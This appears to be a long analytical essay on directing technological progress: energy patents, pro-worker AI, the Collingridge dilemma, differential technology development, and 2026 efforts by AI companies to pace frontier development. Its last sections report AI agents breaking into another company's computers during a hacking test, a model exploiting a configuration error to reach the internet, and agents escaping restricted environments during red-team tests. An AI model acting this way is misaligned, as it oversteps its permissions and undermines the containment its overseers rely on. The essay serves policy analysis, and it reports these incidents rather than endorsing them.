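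In 2012 Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues applied the theory to energy. Inventors prefer the more advanced field because they can build on more knowledge and sell to more customers. If dirty technology is ahead, they keep improving it, and clean technology falls further behind. A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. Once clean technology has caught up, inventors choose it for their own profit and the government can stop paying. A temporary subsidy is enough only if the two kinds of energy are close substitutes, since otherwise customers would go on demanding both.

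The push may not have to be large. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, shows that clean technology can catch up faster when it builds on knowledge from other fields, which can prevent lock-in entirely. Electric cars, for example, use lithium-ion batteries, which came onto the market in 1991 for Sony's camcorders.

### What car-industry patents show

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the theory on car makers and their suppliers. They counted only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, which leaves out most trivial ones. Between 1978 and 2005, they found about 6,400 "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and about 18,700 "dirty" ones, for combustion engines.

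The price of oil changes for everyone at once, so it's hard to separate its effect from everything else that happens in the same year. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company, based on where it had patented before the study period. For a company with 80 percent of its early patents in Germany and 20 percent in the United States, for example, the price would be an average of the German and American prices, weighted 80 to 20. Fuel taxes differ a lot between countries, so companies faced different prices in the same year.

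A company facing a 10 percent higher fuel price took out about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Companies with many dirty patents also tended to produce more of them, as did companies whose inventors worked near others developing dirty technology. This is the path dependence the theory predicts. In a simulation, a permanent 40 percent rise in fuel prices from 2005 would have made the stock of clean knowledge equal to the dirty stock by about 2020.

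This is strong evidence that prices affect the direction of invention in a fiercely competitive industry, but weaker evidence about the cars themselves, because many patents never become products. Countries with high fuel taxes may also have had other green policies, although the study controlled for some of them.

### AI that assists workers or replaces them

Acemoglu now makes a similar case about AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate this with electricians. An electric cable stripper speeds up an existing task, but its effect on pay is uncertain because faster work may also get cheaper. A robot that installs cables makes the electrician's skill obsolete, but fibre-optic networks gave electricians new work that required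 new expertise.

They regard only the creation of new tasks as clearly good for workers. New tasks have been very important, as more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had a specialty that did not exist in 1940. They think AI could create such tasks too, by helping a nurse or a mechanic make difficult judgements, but they think companies invest too little in this and too much in automation.

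Employers may automate to avoid sharing profits with workers, even when this reduces the total gain. Suppose a worker produces goods worth $100 an hour and earns $80, but could earn only $50 elsewhere. The employer keeps $20. A machine that makes $90 of goods an hour and costs $65 to run would leave the employer with $25, so the employer buys it. The worker moves to the $50 job and loses $30 an hour. The total gain to employer and worker falls from $50 an hour ($100 of goods minus the $50 the worker could earn elsewhere) to $25 ($90 minus $65).

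Taxes also encourage automation. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25 percent or more and equipment and software at only about 5 percent. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $110 when a machine does. Taxes of 25 and 5 percent raise those costs to $125 and $115.50, so the employer automates.

Acemoglu and colleagues also blame path dependence. The leading AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation to other companies, and start-ups make products that those companies might buy. Expectations may reinforce this. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models automation as a coordination game in which expectations of automation can be self-fulfilling.

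Their nine policy proposals include equal taxes on hiring and on equipment, stricter antitrust enforcement, and more control for workers over data that records their expertise. They also want governments to use their buying power, which is large in American health care, where public insurance pays 43 percent of the bill. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) suggests a cheaper measure, which is to design tests that score people and AI working together. AI researchers compete for high scores on standard tests, so such tests would give them a reason to build better assistants.

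In *Steering Technological Progress* (2021), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz work out when such steering is worth its cost. Their model has a planner who can choose technologies but can't transfer income. Suppose one technology would leave workers $3 better off and owners $5 worse off than the most productive alternative. The planner chooses it if an extra dollar is worth more than 5/3 times as much to a worker as to an owner.

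A government may also be able to redistribute income instead of steering technology. If it loses 20 cents of every dollar it transfers, giving workers $3 costs owners $3.75, which is better than steering. If it loses half of every dollar, the same $3 costs owners $6, and steering is better. In the latest version of their paper, from March 2026, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering helps more where safety nets are less efficient. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first. Past a critical point they fall, and redistribution becomes the better policy.

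In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can tell which technologies are pro-worker. He points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill may lower the pay of those who already had it. Schools can have the same effect, but people don't call them anti-worker. He also thinks Acemoglu and colleagues list policies they like without showing which market failure each would correct.

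Navigation software supports Gans's point about prediction. Korinek and Stiglitz cited it in 2021 as a technology that helps workers, since it lets people who don't know a city work as drivers. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs did rise from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, but their earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average. Ride-hailing apps explain much of both changes. Whether these changes were good for workers depends on whether one means the existing drivers or the new ones.

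Gans is also right that the evidence of market failure is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that nobody has an authoritative estimate of how AI investment divides between automation and assistance. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version of their paper, they claim only that market failures "may lead to underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. But the argument about taxes is stronger, because it doesn't require anyone to sort technologies into good and bad.

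### Whether replacement will win anyway

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think all this can achieve little in the long run. They agree that AI will assist people while its abilities remain limited, but they expect systems that replace people to be far more competitive later. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

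If AI does 90 percent of a job and a person has to do the rest, that person can produce at most ten times as much as before. At 99 percent the limit is a hundred times, and full automation removes this limit. A company that removes the last human step may therefore gain more than one that improves all the other steps.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that a machine has to be almost flawless to work alone but only has to be useful to assist a person. How long this difference protects workers depends on how often the AI fails. Suppose an error costs $1,000 and a human checker catches nine errors in ten. If the AI fails in 1 percent of jobs, the checker saves $9 per job. If it fails in 0.1 percent, the checker saves only 90 cents, which is probably less than the checking costs. Acemoglu and colleagues doubted in February 2026 that AI would soon be able to do everything people can do. They may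 be right, but the best systems can already complete much longer tasks alone than they could a year or two ago, so a division of labour that depends on AI being unreliable is unlikely to be permanent.

Drago hopes that assistants can stay ahead because individual customers outnumber large companies. Developers of assistants could therefore sell more copies, get feedback sooner and improve faster, as solar manufacturers did. He wants this to start soon, because people who have lost their incomes can't buy assistants.

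His comparison with solar power has an important weakness. A kilowatt-hour from a solar panel does the same work as one from coal, so solar only had to become cheap. An AI assistant also needs a person to use it, and that person's wage doesn't fall by 20 percent with every doubling. Knowledge gained from one kind of AI may also help develop the other. Assistants can record how experts work, and Acemoglu and colleagues report that companies increasingly train AI on their own employees' performance. Subsidizing assistants could then speed up the replacement of workers, unless workers controlled the recordings.

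Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute:

- **Joint performance.** Researchers can compare people using AI with the AI alone, in the same job and at the same cost, and repeat the comparison as the systems improve. If people keep adding something, assistants have a future.
- **Response to prices.** Economists could copy the car study and compare AI developers whose customers face different taxes on labour. If the developers build different products, steering works. If they all converge on the same systems, Barnett and colleagues are probably right.
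- **Leakage.** If companies with the most widely used assistants are also the quickest to replace the people using them, a head start for assistants won't last.

There is some evidence of the first kind, and it mostly favours Barnett and colleagues. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. Similarly, in chess, a person with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years after Kasparov's defeat in 1997, but people now add little to the best programs.

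These experiments tested particular tasks, often with older systems and crude ways for people and AI to work together. They also don't cover new tasks, where Acemoglu and colleagues expect the largest benefits. Experiments can't test work that doesn't exist yet, such as web design in 1980. But people would keep the new tasks only if AI could not soon do them too, and past technologies are little guide to whether it could.

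### Whether governments choose well

Steering can also fail because governments back the wrong technology. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, examines six American programmes to develop commercial technology. Four, including the supersonic airliner, a nuclear breeder reactor and synthetic fuels, were almost complete failures, and only the communications satellite programme clearly succeeded. Politicians kept paying for projects after the case for them had collapsed, because the money supported jobs in their districts.

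Cohen and Noll thought the sixth programme, solar power, had made real progress before the Reagan administration cut its budget in the 1980s. Its sales at the time would have made it look like another failure, so how we judge a government's choices depends heavily on when we judge them.

A government can also cause a lock-in. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power largely because the US Navy had developed them for submarines. They were well suited to submarines, but other designs might have been better for power stations. By the time anyone could compare the designs fairly, engineers had much more experience with light-water reactors.

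The best evidence that officials can spend well comes from smaller grants. Sabrina Howell (2017) studied American energy start-ups that had applied for government research grants. Officials had ranked the applicants, so she could compare otherwise very similar companies just above and just below the cut-off. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent, and increased its patents and revenue. Much larger grants at a later stage had little effect. This suggests that governments do better by giving many companies small grants to test ideas than by giving a few companies large grants to develop them.

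Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about China, which subsidizes many competing companies and lets most of them fail. They aren't sure that so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States.

Taxing what a government wants less of requires even less judgement. The fuel taxes in the car study left companies to choose between batteries, hybrids and hydrogen, so officials didn't have to know which would succeed. Automation is harder to tax this way, because an inspector can measure the carbon in a litre of petrol but not how much of a person's job a piece of software has replaced. A robot tax would therefore lead to disputes about what counts as a robot. Cutting the tax on labour would avoid these disputes, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

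## Whether foresight is good enough to steer by

Officials can tax petrol without guessing what will replace petrol engines, but they have to know that burning petrol causes harm. When cars were new, nobody knew how much harm it caused. David Collingridge, a British scholar of how societies make decisions about technology, thought that the harms of a new technology are usually unknown. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he asked what people could do about this.

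### The Collingridge dilemma

According to Collingridge, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can change the technology. While it is new, they can change it easily but know too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but suburbs, refineries and millions of jobs depend on cars. Collingridge called this growing interdependence entrenchment, which is close to what Arthur called lock-in.

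*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the dilemma as a frequent but not inevitable conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. Supersonic flight largely escaped the dilemma because physicists understood the sonic boom early, so the FAA could restrict supersonic flights three years before Concorde carried a passenger. Governments learned late about the damage from CFCs but still phased them out.

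Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast much better, so he looked for ways to make technologies easier to change. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and is easy to put right. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, his practical advice included keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and being wary of projects with high fixed costs or long lead times. For example, an electricity company that adds solar panels every year can stop next year, but if it stops halfway through building a nuclear power station, it will have spent billions on a plant that produces no electricity.

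This flexibility can cost more, because large units are often cheaper to run. Collingridge also thought competition made technologies harder to correct, because rivals tend to improve the same design and stop looking for alternatives.

Croy objects that the remedy requires a forecast too. A developer has to decide how much to spend on flexibility, which depends on how common and how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. He adds that people who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer the flexible design. He thinks developers usually know something, and recommends that they include some corrigible options among those they develop.

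Croy is right that people need a forecast, but the forecast can be very rough. Suppose a mistake would cost 100 with a rigid design and 10 with a flexible one, and the flexible design costs 1 more. The flexible design is worth buying if the chance of a mistake is above 1/90, or about 1.1 percent. Someone who can't tell whether the chance is 5 percent or 50 percent can still make the right choice, because both are above that threshold.

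### Judging cars in hindsight

Dertouzos was more pessimistic about human judgement than Collingridge was. He argued that if people cannot tell even in hindsight whether cars were a good thing, they can hardly judge in advance which technologies to forgo. In the excerpts that Foresight Institute published, he favoured continuing AI research and waiting to see whether the dangers are real.

People disagree about cars partly because they value mobility, safety and clean air differently, and evidence will not settle that. But steering a technology seldom requires judging it as a whole. Someone can be undecided about cars and still be sure that seat belts were a good idea and leaded petrol a bad one. Dertouzos's objection is therefore much stronger against giving up a whole field than against banning one dangerous design.

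Leaded petrol also shows that knowing about a danger early may not be enough to prevent it. Companies began selling it in 1923, and by 1925 public health researchers were warning that the exhaust could poison people. Genus and Stirling describe how Robert Kehoe, a scientist whose work the lead industry funded, became the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and how his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The United States did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s. A second, independent group of experts would have helped more than better forecasting.

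Waiting to see whether a technology causes harm is reasonable when the harm builds up slowly and people can undo it. It would be a poor policy for mirror life, since the first escape might be irreversible.

### What an imperfect test is worth

Between waiting and refusing, people can often test a technology before they release it. Suppose that releasing one now brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 100 with probability 0.1. The expected value is

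0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

so never releasing it, which is worth 0, would be better. Now suppose a test costs 1, raises no false alarms and catches the harm with probability *d*. If the developers release the technology only when it passes, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 100 − 1 = 10d − 2

Testing is better than never releasing when *d* is above 0.2, so even a test that misses three-quarters of harmful technologies is worth having. At *d* = 0.8, testing is worth 6, and a perfect test would be worth 8. False alarms reduce the value. A test with *d* = 0.8 that also rejected a fifth of harmless technologies would be worth 4.2.

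The developers don't need to know the probability of harm precisely either. If that probability is *p*, and *d* stays at 0.8 with no false alarms, testing is worth 9 − 30p and releasing without a test is worth 10 − 110p. Testing is the best of the three policies whenever *p* is between 1.25 and 30 percent, so an expert whose estimate was wrong by a factor of ten could still give the right advice.

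A company may skip the test even if it knows all this. Suppose it would keep the whole gain of 10 but pay only 5 of the 100 in damage, with the public bearing the rest. It can then expect 8.5 from releasing the technology at once and 7.9 from testing first. The company has enough foresight here, but somebody else has to make it pay for the damage or require the test.

Some harms appear only when many people use a technology, or only after years, so no early test will detect them. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both by scaling up and by waiting. Scaling up is risky because the firm can't reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits. The firm also gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from harm.

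Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would take the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further. The cap changes as evidence arrives. A firm that knows more than the regulator may choose to go slower. The regulator can allow this because the firm is less cautious than society, so anything that makes the firm slow down would worry society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator never has reason to abandon later.

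The regulator doesn't have to know what the firm knows, which makes the result useful when officials understand less than engineers. But the regulator needs its own estimate of the odds and a way to enforce the cap. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals that might be outside the regulator's reach.

Slower development is not always safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares fixed rules for pacing AI and finds that their effect depends on how productive safety research is. If that research is only a quarter as productive as in the model's main estimate, a ceiling on risk raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because staying under the ceiling slows development so much that people face a lower risk for longer. For example, a 1 percent risk each month for a year adds up to about 11 percent, but half that risk each month for three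 years adds up to about 17 percent. The paper also finds that the comparison depends on how it measures danger, so the 20.1 points are not a reliable forecast. Still, anyone choosing such a rule should have some idea of what researchers will achieve in the extra time.

### Putting protection first

Bostrom's completion conjecture implies that people will probably develop most dangerous technologies eventually if research continues. He therefore proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive. His principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce such risks.

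Suppose a dangerous technology has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe until a complete defence exists. If the defence comes 20 years after the technology, the total risk is about 18 percent. Delaying the technology by five years and bringing the defence forward by five cuts the gap to 10 years and the risk to just under 10 percent. Delaying both by five years leaves the risk at about 18 percent. So a planner has to know which technology endangers people and which protects them, but not when either will arrive.

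Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into a tool for governments and research funders. They distinguish technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it:

- Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less harmful, like a filter on a factory chimney.
- Defensive technologies protect people from the outside, like a vaccine.
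- Substitutes provide a similar benefit at lower risk, like solar power in place of coal.

This approach requires people to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and to change the relative timing of inventions. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and they present the approach as one consideration among several. According to the original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022), the approach can help even late in the spread of a harmful technology. This partly answers Collingridge, because people who already know the harm don't have to forecast it, and a substitute can let them replace an entrenched technology without giving up its benefits. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), has a new name but keeps the same two requirements.

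In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a variant called d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025) he recommends building technologies that favour defence over attack and do not give more power to a central authority. His examples include better indoor air, early detection of epidemics from wastewater, and vaccines that ordinary medical facilities could make from public instructions. Many of these would be useful even if the feared disaster never came, so his approach requires less foresight about particular disasters than Bostrom's. It does require judging whether a tool favours defenders and whether it will concentrate power.

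Buterin is reluctant to slow technology down in general. He thinks delay has large downsides, and that whoever cheats most will get ahead unless a totalitarian government prevents it. He accepts that restraint has worked so far for nuclear weapons, but doesn't expect it to work forever. The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, shares his unease about slowing technology but thinks people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones. Nielsen also points out that markets often supply too little safety. A restaurant owner who installs an air filter, for instance, pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Nielsen adds that Buterin doesn't specify how to change these markets.

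The objection Buterin takes most seriously is that powerful AI may arrive before the defences. His first answer is to make people liable for the harm their AI systems do, and to make the owners of equipment that an AI hacks liable too. If that is not enough, he would prepare a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop unless major international bodies renewed their permission every week. Governments could prepare such a cut without knowing when they would need it, which fits Collingridge's advice to keep options open. But the cut would help only if clear warning signs came before the disaster.

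*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. If there were five independent kinds and a 90 percent chance of defending against each, the chance of defending against all five would be only 59 percent. The paper accepts that faster work on defence could still prevent some disasters.

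### Technologies that serve both attack and defence

One objection is that most technologies help attackers as well as defenders. Much of the knowledge that helps biologists design a vaccine would also help them make a virus more dangerous, and software that finds security flaws is useful to both a hospital and a thief. A missile shield can make it safer for its owner to strike first. If every technology were equally useful to both sides, neither Sandbrink and colleagues nor Buterin could recommend one over another.

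But some technologies are more useful for defence than for attack. An air filter is of little use as a weapon, and a finished vaccine is much less dangerous than the laboratory that developed it. Funders can often choose which product or design to support, even when the underlying science has many uses. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether engineers could go further and build technologies that work only when used for defence. This seems very difficult for general-purpose tools, because the same action may be defence in one setting and attack in another.

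When engineers can't separate the two uses, it matters who gets the technology first. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models large organizations that get new capabilities first and small ones that get them *T* years later. If defence depends on what large organizations can do and attack on what small ones can do, then

defence / attack = (s / o) × (1 + g)^T

Here *g* is the yearly growth of scientific capabilities, and *s* and *o* are the rates at which those capabilities yield protective and offensive uses. With a delay of 20 years, raising growth from 1 to 3 percent improves the ratio by 48 percent, even if science produces far more weapons than defences. Slowing all science would let the small organizations catch up.

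The model also allows for AI that immediately gives small organizations a share *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise wait for. If *x* is one half, the same faster growth improves the ratio by only 17 percent. The model assumes that large organizations defend and small ones attack, but Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI disaster. If he is right, giving large organizations a longer lead could make things worse. Steering a dual-use technology therefore requires forecasting who will use it as well as what it can do.

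### Institutions for foresight

The United States Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies before lawmakers voted on them. It produced about 750 reports under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In a 1983 study, it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from doing so. In 1984, another of its papers concluded that a near-perfect defence against Soviet nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on, but Congress kept funding President Reagan's missile defence programme.

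Bimber found that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment kept the trust of both parties by presenting options and avoiding recommendations. This makes its influence hard to measure, since lawmakers could cite the same report to support opposing choices. A new Republican majority that wanted to cut Congress's own spending closed the office in 1995.

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed anticipatory governance, which combines studies of possible futures, public discussion, and work by social scientists inside laboratories. It aims to prepare people for several futures without predicting which one will come. Guston's colleague Erik Fisher tried the laboratory part by regularly asking engineers what they were deciding and why. He reported that they changed some of their experiments and safety practices as a result. The changes were small but came early,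 when Collingridge thought change was easiest.

Walter Valdivia and Guston, writing for Brookings (2016), proposed permanent centres for responsible innovation at universities and national laboratories, modelled partly on the boards that protect people in medical research. Those boards can refuse permission, as they could with Covid challenge trials. A centre that could only advise would probably change fewer decisions.

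Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out the best-known framework for responsible innovation in 2013. It asks researchers to anticipate effects, include people outside the project, examine their own assumptions, and change course in response. They had helped apply these ideas to the British geoengineering test that was cancelled in 2012. The team planned to pump water up a kilometre-long hose held by a balloon, which would have done almost no physical harm. A review panel asked for more work on public engagement and wider effects, and the funder postponed the test. The team later cancelled it, citing a patent application by people connected with the project and the lack of rules for geoengineering. The review clearly caused the delay, but how much it contributed to the cancellation is less clear.

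Genus and Stirling report that critics often see such public engagement as marginal because people with more power make the main commitments elsewhere, often earlier. Officials may then ask the public how to introduce a technology but not whether to choose a different one. Collingridge didn't solve this problem either, since he never explained how to give the people affected real influence.

Funders can also pay people to look for problems. Rathenau Instituut's *Do not only apply precaution afterwards* cites NanoNext, a Dutch nanotechnology programme that organized critical research alongside its main work. It contrasts this with the ban on three neonicotinoid pesticides, which came only after scientists and campaigners exposed flaws in the accepted risk assessments. Independent critics might also have caught Kehoe's mistake about lead much sooner.

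### How experts have misjudged AI

Kurzweil forecast computing power better than its social effects, but many specialists have had trouble forecasting advances in computing too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 percent and the superforecasters at 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

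In 2026, the institute reported a similar problem in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*. Recent test results suggested that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. These results mostly concern tests with clear scores, and they are weaker evidence of when AI will change medicine or employment. The institute's June 2026 survey used a much more demanding standard, AI that outperforms most leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, but it is too early to check that forecast.

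Errors that mostly go in one direction are easier to plan for than random ones. Suppose experts expect a dangerous capability in five years, and such capabilities have recently arrived in half the predicted time. A government that needs three years to prepare should have started six months ago. If progress then slows, preparing early will have wasted money, but that may be much less harmful than preparing too late.

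People may also respond to a forecast by building what it warns about. Technology and Society gives the example of the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which told President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. The letter was right about the bombs and helped start the Manhattan Project, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build an atomic bomb.

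## Whether rival AI developers can slow down together

AI developers know more about their rivals than the Americans who raced to build the atomic bomb knew about Germany. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

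Falling behind may also be more damaging in AI than in any earlier technology, because developers use their current models to build the next ones, a process they call recursive self-improvement. Nobody has reached its full form, in which a model would build its successor without human help. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that about 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If the estimate is right, a company that stops for six months misses as much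 progress as it used to make in a year.

Some specialists think the companies exaggerate. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who thinks they are "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". If he is right, a company loses less by slowing down than it fears. But companies act on what they believe, so Kurzweil's economic imperative should be strongest where they expect to gain the most.

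### Signs that competition overrides caution

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its next models, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This comes close to making the economic imperative company policy. When leads are only a few months long, Anthropic will seldom be far enough ahead to meet the condition for pausing.

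Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before. This spending makes stopping more expensive, because an idle data centre loses value almost as fast as a busy one. Much of it pays for serving customers, so it doesn't prove that anyone is ignoring safety. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and it warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

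President Trump has refused to slow AI down. CBS News reported that in late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" the industry. His refusal matters more than any one company's policy because only the federal government could bind every American developer, but a later president could reverse it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, wrote at the end of November that calls for new restrictions were building as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

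### The calls for a common pace

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" and argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause development of the most capable AI models. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) criticized this position, saying it would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in if its competitors stopped.

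In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", choosing the word "pace" over "pause". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a reader who explains that a pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not fitting a giant rocket engine to the car. The letter didn't delay any product, but its signatories have some influence because companies compete hard for skilled researchers. Amodei claims that when recruits tell other employers that they turned them down for Anthropic because of a safety practice, those employers soon take more interest in that practice.

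Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on September 12. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry control the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

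These endorsements were easy to make. Admitting evaluators is harder because companies have trade secrets to protect, and the companies have not fully kept their promise to admit them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the companies with letting evaluators in but finds that evaluators have less access than employees.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI has stopped work on its strongest models more than once. In July 2026 its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks alone, broke into the computers of the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September another model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause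 over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks.

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June, and Amodei later estimated that this had used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to make the model's behaviour more reliable and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy the model.

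| Step | What the company gave up | For how long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Sales and much of its lead | About four months | Narrowed the gap, in Amodei's view |
| OpenAI's August pause | Part of its training | Two weeks | No clear gain |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An October launch | About a month, until it offered GPT-6.2 Astra | Google began releasing Gemini 4 models |
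| Anthropic delays pretraining | An earlier start on its next model | At least six weeks | Google went on releasing models |

It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and November 18, and Google says the last one came first in a ranking of coding agents. But Google must have been preparing these models for months, so it would probably have released them anyway. Investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

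During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed. Since the pause followed an incident, managers may have been protecting the company as much as the public. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint because it followed no incident. But techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can confirm the new one. Anthropic's prospectus, filed a month earlier, did mention a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have brought legal trouble.

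These companies changed dates, mostly by a few weeks, and none of them permanently gave up a capability. OpenAI was selling a stronger model soon after it shelved GPT-6.1. This is evidence that a company in a close race can wait briefly, but it is weak evidence about what companies would do if they had to wait a year.

### How much time a delay buys

Pausing pretraining for six weeks may delay AI progress by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks his model's estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers kept running smaller experiments during the pause, so they can begin the postponed run with better methods.

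Anthropic has also adopted an experimental policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days and lets an agency extend the wait.

A simple calculation shows why a wait matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose that the first new generation of models takes *T* months to develop and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. If developers also wait *W* months before using each new generation, *k* generations take

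T × (2 − 2^(1−k)) + k × W

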